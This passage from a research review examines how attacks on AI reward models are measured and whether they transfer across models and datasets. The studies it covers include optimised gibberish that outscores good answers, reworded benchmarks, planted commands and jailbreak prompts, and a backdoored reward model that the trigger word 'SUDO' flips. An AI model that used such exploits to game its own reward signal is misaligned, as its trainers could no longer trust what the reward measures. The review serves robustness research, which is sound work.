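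A study can measure an attack's success by the share of responses that succeed or the share of prompts with at least one success. When Zhang and Huo's team attacked a second reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, they generated eight responses for each of 100 prompts. In one version of the attack, 743 of the 800 responses (92.9%) beat the reference, and 94 of the prompts had at least one success. These rates are close only because six prompts accounted for 48 of the 57 failures. The gap could be large for a weaker attack. If each response had an independent 10% chance of success, 57% of prompts would have at least one success in eight attempts.

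This clustering also increases the margin of error. Responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so a standard error based on 100 prompts, about 2.6 points, is more realistic than the roughly 0.9 points obtained by treating the 800 responses as independent.

Bukharin and colleagues show how much a stricter definition of a successful attack can change a result. In a simulation where another reward model was the judge, they first counted an attack as successful whenever the target and the judge ranked two responses differently. TextFooler, the synonym attack, succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts. They then required the target to give the response an above-average score and the judge to give it an exceptionally low one, and TextFooler's success rate fell to zero. Adv-RM's success rate was 100% under both definitions.

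Success rates also depend on how many attempts an attack makes and how much it searches. In that simulation, Adv-RM made four attempts per prompt and TextFooler at least 50, so equal success rates would not have meant equally efficient attacks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares two search budgets against a model that scores texts for a search engine. Adversarial training appeared to reduce the success rate much more with the smaller budget than with the larger one, so a defence can look effective because the attacker stopped early.

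As a baseline, random tokens outscored GPT-5's answers in 0% of cases on the Llama-based Skywork model and 1% on the Qwen-based one. The gibberish attack's high success rates therefore come from the patterns its search found, and the reward models do not give high scores to gibberish in general.

### How the judge changes the result

In the Adv-RM results given earlier, the success rate against Llama-Nemotron 70B was 83% (standard error 5.1 points) according to human annotators, 71% (4.1) according to DeepSeek-R1 and 24% (3.7) according to Llama 405B. If we treat the samples as independent, the 12-point gap between the humans and DeepSeek-R1 has a standard error of 6.6 points, so it could be due to chance. The 59-point gap between the humans and Llama 405B is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

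Part of that larger gap may come from requiring Llama 405B to choose the same response regardless of the order in which the two were shown. When it did not confirm a success, it may have chosen the adversarial response both times, or a different response each time. The published success rates don't separate these cases. The four human annotators, who judged 50 samples per attack method, could also rate two responses as similar in quality.

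No fixed correction would make the judges agree, because the gaps between them vary from one experiment to another. For TextFooler attacks on Skywork-Gemma 27B, DeepSeek-R1 counted far more successes than the humans did, and Llama 405B counted far fewer. For Adv-RM attacks on Nemotron-4 340B, all three counts were nearly the same.

The choice of judge can also change which reward model looks safer. With Llama 405B as the judge, Adv-RM succeeded 24% of the time against Llama-Nemotron 70B and 82% of the time against Nemotron-4 340B. With human judges, the rates were 83% and 79%, a difference well within the margin of error. Llama 405B and Llama-Nemotron 70B come from the same model family and may make some of the same mistakes, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

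### Checking that the better answer is still better

A perturbation can change which response people would prefer and so make the original label wrong, as in the earlier example about politeness. Researchers use several checks to prevent this.

**Similarity thresholds.** Wu and colleagues required altered texts to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the originals, calculated from lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. They applied this threshold to texts altered by translation into Spanish and back, conversion to speech and back, or deletion of a word. A threshold can exclude texts that have become unrecognisable, but it can miss a short change that matters, such as the loss of the word "not". Wu and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand on a small scale, and acknowledge that these are not strictly guaranteed to keep the same meaning.

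Wu and colleagues put quotation marks around both responses, because putting them around only one might make it slightly worse. Pathmanathan and Huang changed only the chosen response when they tested added length, capital letters, repetition and misspellings. If a reward model deducts one point for misspellings, adding them to both responses leaves the margin between them unchanged, but adding them only to the chosen response lowers the margin by one point. Drops from these two designs are therefore not comparable, even if both studies call the perturbation "misspelling".

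The studies checked their data in different ways. Liu and colleagues had three law students, supervised by attorneys, review all 784 pairs in the legal and compliance part of their benchmark. The flawed answers were almost exactly as long as the sound ones, so length can't explain the results. Tiwari and colleagues combined an automated test of equivalence with manual review and discarded pairs that failed. Pathmanathan and Huang asked Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 whether the responses found by their search were still as harmful or harmless as the originals. This check is reasonable for safety data, but it can miss a large loss of helpfulness, because a garbled answer can be just as harmless as the original.

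Zang and colleagues describe their changes to responses as semantically equivalent, but later write that synonyms and translation alter the "semantic core". Confidence fell in nearly all of their 26 reward models under these two changes. If the meaning did change, some of that drop may have been justified.

A similarity threshold that works for chat may fail for code or mathematics. A misspelled word rarely makes a travel recommendation worse than its alternative, but one wrong character can stop a program from running, and one wrong digit can make a solution incorrect. The altered text would probably still pass the threshold because it is almost identical to the original.

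Changing both responses doesn't solve this problem, because the rejected program is often already wrong, so the change does it less harm. Suppose random typing errors break 20% of the correct programs in a dataset, and every rejected program was already broken. Neither program in those pairs would work. A perfect judge of correctness would have to guess and would choose the wrong program in half of them, so its measured accuracy would fall by 10 points even though it assessed every program correctly.

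Code and mathematics allow stricter checks than chat. Wu and colleagues used a tool that shortens Python programs without changing what they do. They also added the rejected code after the chosen program's final return statement, where it never runs. Researchers can run tests to check that such changes leave a program's behaviour the same, and in mathematics they can compare the final answers before and after a rewording.

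### What a study needs to report

For its result to be comparable with others, a study should report at least the following:

- the exact reward model, dataset and number of pairs, and why any pairs were left out;
- accuracy before and after the change on the same pairs, with the number of rankings that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right (effect sizes also require the individual scores);
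- whether the prompt, the chosen response or the rejected response changed, and how often people confirmed that the better answer was still better, with separate figures for chat, code and mathematics;
- for an optimised attack, the reference answer, the length limit, the search budget, the number of attempts per prompt, the definition of success and the success rate of random or unoptimised text;
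- the judge, its instructions, how it handled ties, and how often it agreed with people on a sample of the same attacks;
- standard errors that take into account that responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

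## What happens to the findings when the dataset changes?

Suppose an attack lowers one reward model's accuracy by 20 points and another's by 10, and researchers then repeat it on a second dataset. The direction of the result persists if the attack still lowers accuracy, and the size persists if the drops are still about 20 and 10 points. The ranking persists if the first model still loses more than the second, which can happen even when the sizes change, for example to 8 and 4 points.

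When researchers have compared findings across datasets, the effects have usually kept their direction but changed in size. The ranking stayed the same in some comparisons and reversed completely in at least one.

### Four categories of one benchmark

Wu and colleagues tested the 28 changes in reWordBench on seven scalar reward models and three generative ones. Nine of the changes use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or placing the chosen response in the prompt with an instruction to ignore it. Ten imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors and speech recognition mistakes. The other nine each target one subject. Four edit Python programs, one edits mathematics answers, and four add a jailbreak prompt, which is text written to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules.

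The standard reward model that Wu and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 lost accuracy in all four RewardBench categories, with losses ranging from 9.2 points on Safety to 20.7 on Reasoning.

The effects on accuracy are not directly comparable across categories, because each category includes different changes. Only Reasoning includes the edits to Python programs, some of which greatly reduce accuracy. One edit adds the comment "bad" to every line of the chosen program and "good" to every line of the rejected one, and it cut the accuracy of the ten public models by 35 to 86 points. Safety includes the jailbreak prompts, the first of which raised the accuracy of seven of the ten models.

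Paraphrasing allows a fairer comparison because it is the same kind of change in each category. The table shows how many points of accuracy the standard model lost.

| Category | All changes | Paraphrase only |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| Chat Hard | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| Safety | 9.2 | 11.8 |

Safety appears to be the most robust category when all changes are counted together, but it is the least robust to paraphrasing. One possible reason is that HelpSteer2 consists of open-ended conversations and has no dedicated safety data. Wu and colleagues also report a paraphrase drop of 4.9 points for Reasoning. However, they say they did not paraphrase mathematics or code, so it is unclear which pairs this figure covers.

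All four categories come from RewardBench, and Wu and colleagues picked the public models from the top of its leaderboard. Part of those models' original accuracy may come from overfitting to RewardBench, which would make the drops larger than on a benchmark that developers had not used to compare models. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because the standard model did not come from the leaderboard and still lost 9 to 21 points.

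### An artefact in the mathematics problems

In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every chosen response puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every rejected response puts it under the heading "Answer". A reward model can therefore rank these pairs correctly without checking any mathematics. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the rest of each solution unchanged.

Nine of the ten public models lost accuracy. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 had the largest drop, the fall from 95% to 73% mentioned earlier, while InternLM2-20B rose from 94% to 95%. Scores fell for the chosen responses and rose for the rejected ones, which suggests that many of the models reward the box itself.

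As with bold text, the size of the drop depends on the dataset as well as the model. If a dataset had the same problems but the box were equally likely to appear in the chosen or the rejected response, the Skywork model's accuracy would be about 84%. That is halfway between its 95% on the original benchmark and its 73% on the swapped version.

### The same attacks on two datasets

Researchers at ETH Zürich ran the same attacks on two datasets in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026). One was the harmlessness test set of HH-RLHF, with 2,312 pairs, and the other was based on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that often attract false answers. In the TruthfulQA pairs, the chosen response was the benchmark's best answer, and the rejected response was a language model's answer that an automatic measure rated as too different from the reference answers.

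The first attack, a guided paraphrase, finds the five tokens in each response that most influence the score and uses GPT-4o to reword the text at those points without changing its meaning. It is an optimised attack because it repeats this process until the ranking flips, up to 15 times. The second attack adds a warning to the chosen response, such as a statement that it may be harmful or misleading, and an endorsement to the rejected one. The researchers tried up to five pairs of phrases and counted a success if any pair flipped the ranking.

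The table shows accuracy before the attacks and the percentage of initially correct rankings that each attack flipped. The first figure in each cell is for HH-RLHF and the second for TruthfulQA.

| Reward model | Initial accuracy | Flipped by paraphrase | Flipped by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 53.0 / 14.4 | 53.2 / 60.0 | 76.0 / 99.4 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 61.9 / 28.4 | 41.0 / 63.1 | 36.0 / 85.0 |
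| Skywork-V2, Qwen 4B | 63.8 / 28.4 | 37.8 / 64.1 | 33.1 / 71.9 |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9 / 63.6 | 30.7 / 27.7 | 26.6 / 23.9 |

Both attacks worked on every model and both datasets. The success rate counts only rankings that were correct at the start, so it can't show an attack improving a model. The size of the rates is therefore more informative, and the lowest was 23.9%.

The size of the effect varied between datasets. Added phrases flipped 36% of the Llama-based Skywork model's correct rankings on HH-RLHF and 85% on TruthfulQA, while Poisoned-Reward-7B's rates on the two datasets differed by less than 3 percentage points. The flip rate was higher on TruthfulQA for six of the eight combinations of model and attack.

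If we count flipped rankings as a share of all pairs, rather than of correct rankings, the damage was greater on HH-RLHF than on TruthfulQA in seven of the eight combinations. For example, the paraphrase attack flipped 41% of the Llama-based model's correct rankings on HH-RLHF, which is about 25% of all pairs. On TruthfulQA it flipped 63%, but the model had far fewer correct rankings there, so this was about 18% of all pairs.

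Before any attack, three of the four models preferred the response labelled as wrong in most TruthfulQA pairs. Some labels may be mistaken, since a true answer can differ in wording from the reference answers. For these three models, the attacks were tested only on the minority of pairs that the models had ranked correctly, and those rankings may have been unusually easy to flip.

The added phrases also cast doubt on the researchers' assumption that the chosen response remains better. Adding a false warning that a true answer is misleading makes the answer worse, and some people might no longer prefer it. This matters more on TruthfulQA, where the labels are supposed to reflect truthfulness.

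One effect was about the same size on both datasets. Poisoned-Reward-7B's developers had deliberately corrupted 10% of its training examples so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse the model's preferences. Adding the word flipped 92.5% of its correct rankings on HH-RLHF and 96.9% on TruthfulQA. The model had learned to respond to the word itself, which may be why the content of the answers made so little difference.

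### A weakness on four kinds of task

An earlier finding recurred on four datasets. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called Contrast Instructions, which pairs prompts that look alike but need different answers, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. Given the RAM question, the reward model passes if it scores the RAM answer above the ROM answer.

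Shen and colleagues built tests from questions on Stack Exchange, machine translations, paraphrases of Twitter posts and news summaries. For each task, they used a reward model based on LLaMA-7B and trained on that task's data. To estimate human performance, three of the researchers answered 100 randomly selected examples, and their majority vote counted as the human answer. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Guessing would score 50%.

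| Task | Reward model | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 50.1 | 81.0 |
| Translation | 56.4 | 89.0 |
| Twitter paraphrases | 60.1 | 83.0 |
| News summaries | 47.7 | 78.0 |

The models did little better than chance on all four tasks, although they ranked 75.6% of ordinary test pairs correctly on average. They also scored between 48% and 53% when Shen and colleagues reversed the test, so that the models had to match an answer to one of two prompts. These results are good evidence that the weakness is not specific to one dataset, because the tasks include translation and question answering, which have little in common.

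The gap between the models and the humans also looks fairly stable, at 23 to 33 points. However, a model that ignored the prompt would score about 50%, so the results had little room to get worse on any task. The experiment also can't show whether a ranking of models persists, since every reward model had the same base model.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Even without an attack, a reward model can lose much of its accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in models trained by weak-to-strong learning. In this method, a small reward model learns from the dataset's own labels and then labels new pairs, and a larger model learns from those new labels. The method imitates people having to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

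Le and colleagues used three helpfulness datasets (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three harmlessness datasets (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). The two Anthropic datasets are the two parts of HH-RLHF. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset (in-distribution) and on the other two in the same category (out-of-distribution). As a reference, they also trained the larger models on each dataset's own labels. These are ordinary reward models, so their results show the effect of changing the dataset without a weak supervisor's errors.

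The Llama-based reference model trained on HelpSteer3 ranked 79.3% of pairs correctly on HelpSteer3 but only 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful. Part of this 18.4-point fall has nothing to do with unfamiliar data, because the same base model reached only 72.6% on Anthropic Helpful after training on it. Le and colleagues therefore measure the transfer gap between a source dataset S and a target dataset T:

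transfer gap = accuracy on T after training on T − accuracy on T after training on S

In the example, the gap is 11.7 points, and the remaining 6.7 points reflect Anthropic Helpful being harder. The next table gives all the gaps in points, calculated from the published accuracies. A negative gap means training on the other dataset worked better.

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama 8B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
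| HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 11.7 | 12.9 |
| HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | 11.6 | 13.9 |
| Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | −3.4 | −5.2 |
| Anthropic Harmless | RAIL | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic Harmless | 7.7 | 8.2 |
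| PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL | 9.9 | 10.5 |
| RAIL | Anthropic Harmless | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| RAIL | PKU-SafeRLHF | −7.2 | −7.3 |

Changing the dataset reduced accuracy in 20 of the 24 cases, and the average gap was 5.2 points. The gap was much larger for helpfulness (8.4 points) than for harmlessness (2.0 points). In all four exceptions, the test set was PKU-SafeRLHF, where both models did better after training on a different dataset. The pattern is similar for Llama and Qwen, so the size of the gap seems to depend more on the pair of datasets than on the choice between these two base models.

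Weak supervision added less to the gap than the change of dataset did. With the simplest weak-to-strong method, it lowered scores on unfamiliar datasets by a further 1.2 points on average.

Le and colleagues warn that their datasets differ in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show which difference causes the loss. Prompts in HelpSteer3 average 565 tokens and preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People compared the responses in both datasets, whereas GPT-4 rated those in UltraFeedback. The two helpfulness datasets with the largest gaps between them also differ most in length, but they have different annotators and topics too.

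*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment, in which only the training data varied. The researchers took 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and trained a scoring layer for each on the same fixed language model. They tested every version on the same UltraFeedback pairs, with labels from a single reward model. Accuracy still varied with the training dataset. The size of the learned margins explained only part of this variation. Accuracy also depended on how well the training comparisons were connected to the kind of data in the test.

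A finding can also replicate across models and still fail on another dataset. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 10% of HH-RLHF's training pairs reduced accuracy by only 0.9 points. The paper found a similar pattern in DeBERTa and Gemma, which have different architectures, and concluded that reward models are insensitive to corrupted labels. Label-noise experiments by Zhang, Jing and colleagues support this for HH-RLHF, but the same share of swaps did far more damage with the Skywork-Reward dataset. Insensitivity to corrupted labels is therefore better supported for HH-RLHF than for reward models in general.

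### When the ranking changes

The best scalar model in reWordBench lost its lead under most of the changes, but four of the seven scalar models started within about a point of each other, so a tiny drop could displace the leader. Some rankings changed much more. On the mathematics problems, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from second to fifth of the seven when Wu and colleagues swapped the answer formats. These comparisons show that the model at the top of a leaderboard may not be the best on reworded text. But they all use original and altered versions of one benchmark, so they don't show whether the most vulnerable model on one dataset is also the most vulnerable on another.

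In the ETH Zürich experiments, the four models had the same order of vulnerability to an attack that added phrases on both HH-RLHF and TruthfulQA, with Beaver-7B the most vulnerable and Poisoned-Reward-7B the least. A random order on the second dataset would have had a 1 in 24 chance of matching the first.

The result for paraphrasing is less clear. Beaver-7B was the most vulnerable model on HH-RLHF by 12 points, but it came third on TruthfulQA. The three most vulnerable models on TruthfulQA were within about 4 points of each other, and sampling error alone could explain differences of that size. Poisoned-Reward-7B was the least vulnerable to both attacks on both datasets. It also had the highest initial accuracy on both, so it may simply have had larger margins.

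Le and colleagues found a complete reversal when they compared training methods. The next table compares four ways of training the same Qwen model on HelpSteer3, by the percentage of pairs ranked correctly. The naive method copies the weak model's labels, and the confidence-based method also encourages confident predictions. In SEAM, the larger model writes reasons that help the weak model choose its labels. ANCHOR, which Le and colleagues developed, penalises the larger model if its internal representations move far from where they were before training.

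| Method | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | 76.1 | 72.1 | 56.8 |
| Confidence-based | 73.4 | 71.8 | 57.9 |
| Naive | 72.7 | 67.6 | 59.4 |
| SEAM | 64.2 | 73.2 | 67.6 |

The methods rank in exactly the opposite order on Anthropic Helpful and HelpSteer3. SEAM leads by 8 points on Anthropic Helpful, far more than the standard deviation between training runs, which was below 1 point. ANCHOR, the best method on HelpSteer3, did worse on Anthropic Helpful than the small model that supplied its labels, which scored 59.4%.

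Across all the datasets and both model families, ANCHOR came closest to the reference model in 9.5 of 12 in-distribution tests, counting a tie as half, but in only 11 of 24 out-of-distribution tests. SEAM came closest in 2 of the in-distribution tests and 7 of the out-of-distribution tests. A developer who chose a method from in-distribution results would usually pick ANCHOR, but another method would do better in more than half of the out-of-distribution tests.

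## Do findings about one reward model hold for others?

The answer depends on whether the finding is an attack method, an adversarial example or a weakness. Attack methods have worked on most of the leading reward models that researchers have tried them on. In the clearest test of whether examples transfer, inputs that fooled one reward model mostly failed to fool the others. Some weaknesses appear in nearly every model and others in only a few.

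### Transfer of examples

Adv-RM, the attack by Bukharin and colleagues, uses a comparison reward model to find responses that the target overrates. If a response scores above the target's average for ordinary answers, it earns

reward = r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y)

where r₁ is the target's score, r₂ is the comparison model's score, and λ is a weight that is usually above 1. Other responses earn less.

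Training with this formula makes transfer less likely because it favours responses that exploit only the target model over responses that exploit both models. If λ is 10, for example, a response that scores 3 on the target and 1 on the comparison model earns −7, while one that scores 1 and −2 earns 21. In a simulation, giving the two models equal weight cut the success rate from 93% to 16%.

Adv-RM found a different weakness in each of its three targets, and its examples mostly failed to transfer. The design partly explains this result. Llama-Nemotron 70B was the comparison model in the attacks on Skywork-Gemma 27B and Nemotron-4 340B, so the search had already avoided responses that Llama-Nemotron would score highly. The opposite direction is more informative because the attack on Llama-Nemotron 70B used an in-house Nvidia model for comparison. The responses it found still did not get high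 scores from Nemotron-4 340B.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss responses that all the reward models overrate. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that reward models have separate weaknesses, but it reveals little about how many they share.

*JevAdvBench* reports much more transfer between typed decision models. These models answer a question about a text by choosing from fixed options, such as yes or no, a category, or a level on a scale. For example, a model called Jev correctly assigned the customer question "How many disposable virtual cards can I make per day?" to the category "limit". When the researchers appended a flawed argument for "balance", Jev switched to that option with a confidence of at least 0.96.

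The researchers searched for inputs that misled one model, Jev, then ran the same inputs on eight other models. They used language models to discard edits that changed the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions that each kind of edit flipped.

| Kind of edit | Jev | Eight other models |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording or character changes | 13.4 | 6.1 to 12.2 |
| Added background, opinions or arguments | 67.5 | 54.4 to 90.9 |
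| Planted commands | 76.6 | 44.0 to 84.2 |
| Reordered text or new options | 7.4 | 4.6 to 12.7 |
| All edits | 46.3 | 34.0 to 51.7 |

Added background, opinions and arguments misled five of the eight models more often than they misled Jev. Character changes transferred less well, flipping 24% of Jev's decisions, with a median of 578 attempts per success, but only 7% to 13% of the other models'. One explanation is that inputs transfer when they exploit a tendency the models share, such as accepting a stated argument, but not when the search has fitted them closely to one model.

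Searching against Jev made the inputs stronger. On a sample of questions, the first attempt flipped 13% of Jev's decisions and the full search flipped 43%. The transfer rates cover only the inputs from the full search, so they don't show how much of this gain carried over to the other models.

These rates can't be applied directly to reward models. A decision model receives the question and the possible answers along with the text, so a command or argument planted in the text can favour a particular option. A reward model has no options to choose from and applies a standard learned in training to every response. Adding a flawed argument also makes a response worse, so a lower score could be correct.

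Results varied even among decision models. Planted commands worked least often, 44% and 49% of the time, on two models that do not follow instructions. These models pick the option most similar to the text. New options that closely resembled the correct one fooled them 84% and 61% of the time, compared with 8% for Jev.

### Transfer of the method

The evidence that attack methods transfer between reward models is stronger. Adv-RM worked on all three of its targets, as the success rates given earlier show, and it beat simpler attacks on each. One simpler attack trained an ordinary policy against the reward model for three times the optimal training time. It succeeded 20%, 24% and 18% of the time on the three models, about as often as replacing words with synonyms.

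In their study of gibberish, Zhang and Huo's team attacked two models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. They tested two versions of the attack, which garble text in different ways. In both, a language model learns only from the target reward model's scores, with no comparison model. The table shows the average score of the attack responses and how often they outscored GPT-5's answers.

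| Reward model | GPT-5's average score | Attack | Attack's average score | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based | 17.5 | Version A | 33.6 | 97.6 |
| Llama-based | 17.5 | Version B | 43.8 | 100 |
| Qwen-based | 8.1 | Version A | 16.9 | 97.9 |
| Qwen-based | 8.1 | Version B | 14.8 | 92.9 |

Both versions succeeded on both models, but version B scored higher on the Llama-based model and version A on the Qwen-based one. A researcher who attacked only one model would have picked the wrong version as the stronger attack on the other.

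The prompts also changed between training and testing. The researchers trained the attack on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot. They tested it on 100 prompts from NoveltyBench, which cover factual knowledge, creative writing, subjective questions and requests for something random. The attack therefore doesn't depend on having seen the test prompts.

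However, changing the prompts may have been an easy test, because the gibberish does not seem to address them, and the same kind of text might score well on any prompt. When the prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the attack on the Llama-based model produced repeated programming terms and fragments of several languages. This response scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story.

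Zhang and Huo's team ran a separate search for each reward model and did not try the gibberish from one on the other. Their results therefore show that the method works on both models, but not whether examples found on one would also work on the other. The patterns they found looked different on the two models.

The two models are also closely related. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports training the whole series on 26 million preference pairs. The gibberish study therefore shows that the method works across two base models, but not across different training data. The five reward models in the Adv-RM and gibberish studies come from only two developers, Nvidia and Skywork AI.

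Attack methods don't always transfer between reward models. The search by Tiwari and colleagues, described earlier, worked well on only one of three process reward models. It looked for short strings to add to existing solutions, whereas both of the more successful methods train a language model to write whole responses. This may partly explain the difference in success, but the targeted reward models also calculate scores differently.

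### Recurrence of a weakness

Liu and Bo's team tested eight reward models on RewardHackBench, a benchmark from their HARVE paper that pairs sound answers with flawed ones. The benchmark covers 13 kinds of flaw in five groups: false authority, faulty reasoning, excessive agreement with the user, answers to a different question, and polished writing that hides mistakes. On average, the models preferred the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs.

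The models differ widely around these averages. Testing eight models on 13 kinds of flaw gives 104 results, and ten of them are below 50%, the level of guessing. These ten cover five models and seven kinds of flaw, and no flaw pushed more than two models below 50%. The flaw that one model handles worst would therefore usually not push another model below 50%.

Eight of the ten results lie between 40% and 47%, too close to 50% to show that a model does worse than chance. The test set has 967 pairs, about 74 for each kind of flaw, so each result has a standard error of about 6 points. The two clear failures are GRM-Llama-3.2's result on missing caveats, mentioned earlier, and the smallest Skywork model's 34% on one form of false authority.

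Milder weaknesses recur more often. Seven of the eight models preferred the sound answer in fewer than 70% of pairs for one kind of faulty reasoning, but all eight did so in at least 87% of pairs for the other kind. Testing only the broader category of faulty reasoning would miss this difference.

Model size doesn't predict these results well. The largest model, InternLM2 with 20 billion parameters, averaged 80%, compared with 83% for a Skywork model with 3 billion.

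In *Reward Auditor*, Zang and colleagues tested more models, 26 in total, on chat data with five changes to prompts and five to responses. They conclude that most models have their own pattern of weaknesses. The table shows how many models had a statistically significant drop in confidence in the correct ranking.

| Change | Models affected, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Translating the responses | 22 |
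| Using synonyms in the responses | 20 |
| Adding an irrelevant web link to the prompt | 13 |
| Adding an irrelevant username to the prompt | 12 |
| Adding typing errors to the prompt | 11 |
| Translating, lengthening and reformatting the responses | 11 |
| Reformatting the responses with headings and lists | 9 |
| Lengthening the responses | 4 |
| Adding spaces around punctuation in the prompt | 3 |
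| Adding quotation marks or other emphasis to the prompt | 2 |

Some weaknesses are therefore common among these models and others rare. If one model fails under translation, another picked at random probably will too, but a failure under extra spaces probably won't recur.

The models' patterns of failure also overlap more than the conclusion suggests. Four models had significant losses only under synonyms and translation, and three others had them under the same six changes. Zang and colleagues write that 21 of the 26 models failed under both changes to prompts and changes to responses, but their detailed results show 15 models with significant losses under both kinds and 22 with a loss under at least one.

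The two most common weaknesses, to translation and to synonyms, are also the least certain, because these changes may have altered the meaning of some responses. All 26 models scored the same altered texts, so a fault in the texts would look like a weakness shared by all of them. Adding a username to a prompt is less open to this objection because it doesn't affect which response is better.

### Why equally accurate models can have different weaknesses

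A training dataset rarely determines how a model should behave on every possible input, so models that fit it equally well can differ on new ones. This problem is called underspecification. Suppose the better answers in a preference dataset are usually both longer and more accurate. One reward model might learn to reward length and another accuracy. Both would rank most pairs like those in the dataset correctly, but only the first would give high scores to long, false answers.

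In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models can differ even when trained the same way. They trained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch on general text, changing only the random seed, which determines the model's initial parameters and which text it sees. They then turned each version into a reward model five times, again varying the seed, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

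The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. For the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries and 69.2% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. But when two models with different initial training picked the best of 16 new responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both tasks.

Choosing a different response isn't necessarily a mistake, since several of the 16 may be about equally good. The scores are better evidence of errors. Reward models with different initial training scored a model's top choices significantly lower than that model did. Models that shared its initial training gave those choices higher scores than the others did. This gap remained in the larger models.

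Two reward models that differ only in the order of their training data can disagree strongly on inputs that an attack has selected for disagreement. In a simulation, Bukharin and colleagues used two reward models that differed only in the random seed for that order. Adv-RM learned to write responses that raised one model's score and lowered the other's.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment with ten reward models that shared their training data and a fixed base model, Gemma-2B. The researchers trained only the final scoring layer of each. Across the four parts of RewardBench, the average variance of the ten scores for the same response was above 4, so the scores typically differed from their mean by about 2 points. This may overstate the disagreement, because raw scores from different reward models aren't directly comparable.

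Reward models share some weaknesses despite underspecification. Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of five models to see whether their errors would cancel out. The combination was more robust than a single model, but some errors remained because all five models made them. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and those trained to be helpful overused standard answer formats.

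These results suggest why the three kinds of transfer differ. If a dataset rewards length or a certain format, many models trained on it will learn the same preference and share the resulting weakness. On text unlike anything in the dataset, such as gibberish, the scores depend more on the base model and the random seed. A search can then find errors in many models, but different inputs may fool each one. This explanation fits most of the evidence, though no experiment here tests it directly.

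### Why agreement between related models counts for less

An attack that works on 20 reward models may still exploit only one underlying flaw. In 2025, Liu and Zeng's team examined the top 20 models on RewardBench and found that 16 directly or indirectly used the same base model or had very similar training data. Researchers who choose their targets from the top of such a leaderboard can easily end up testing closely related models.

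Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how many independent models a group is worth when researchers average its scores:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Here J is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula assumes that all the models' errors have the same variance. With ρ = 0, 20 models count as 20 independent models. With ρ = 0.1 they count as 6.9, and with ρ = 0.5 as 1.9. A thousand models with ρ = 0.5 would still count as fewer than two.

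Comparing reward models with one another can't reveal an error that they all share. If ten reward models each added 2 points to any response with a bulleted list, their scores would be the same as if lists really made responses 2 points better and the models had no such bias. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, scores alone can't separate a shared error from a real difference in quality. Researchers need outside evidence to tell the two apart, such as human judgements or a test of whether a program runs.

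Shared ancestry also weakens claims about reward models in general. Suppose an attack succeeds on all 20 models at the top of a leaderboard. If they were independent random draws, up to 14% of all reward models could still resist the attack, by the earlier calculation at the 95% confidence level. But if 16 of them were so closely related that they always gave the same result, the sample would contain only five independent cases, and up to 45% of all reward models could resist it.

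A weakness can seem more common than it is when a study includes many models from one family. Zang and colleagues found that an irrelevant username significantly reduced the confidence of 12 of their 26 reward models. Twelve of the 26 are built on the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, and the username affected nine of those, compared with only three of the other 14. It would therefore be misleading to say that nearly half of reward models have this weakness, since that share depends heavily on how many Llama models the researchers included.

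Results for the six Skywork models in the same study suggest that the base model matters. The username affected all three models built on Llama and none of the three built on Gemma or Qwen. One model in each group belongs to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, so only one of these two was affected even though they had the same source of training data. However, the base model isn't the only influence, because three Llama-based models from other developers were not significantly affected.

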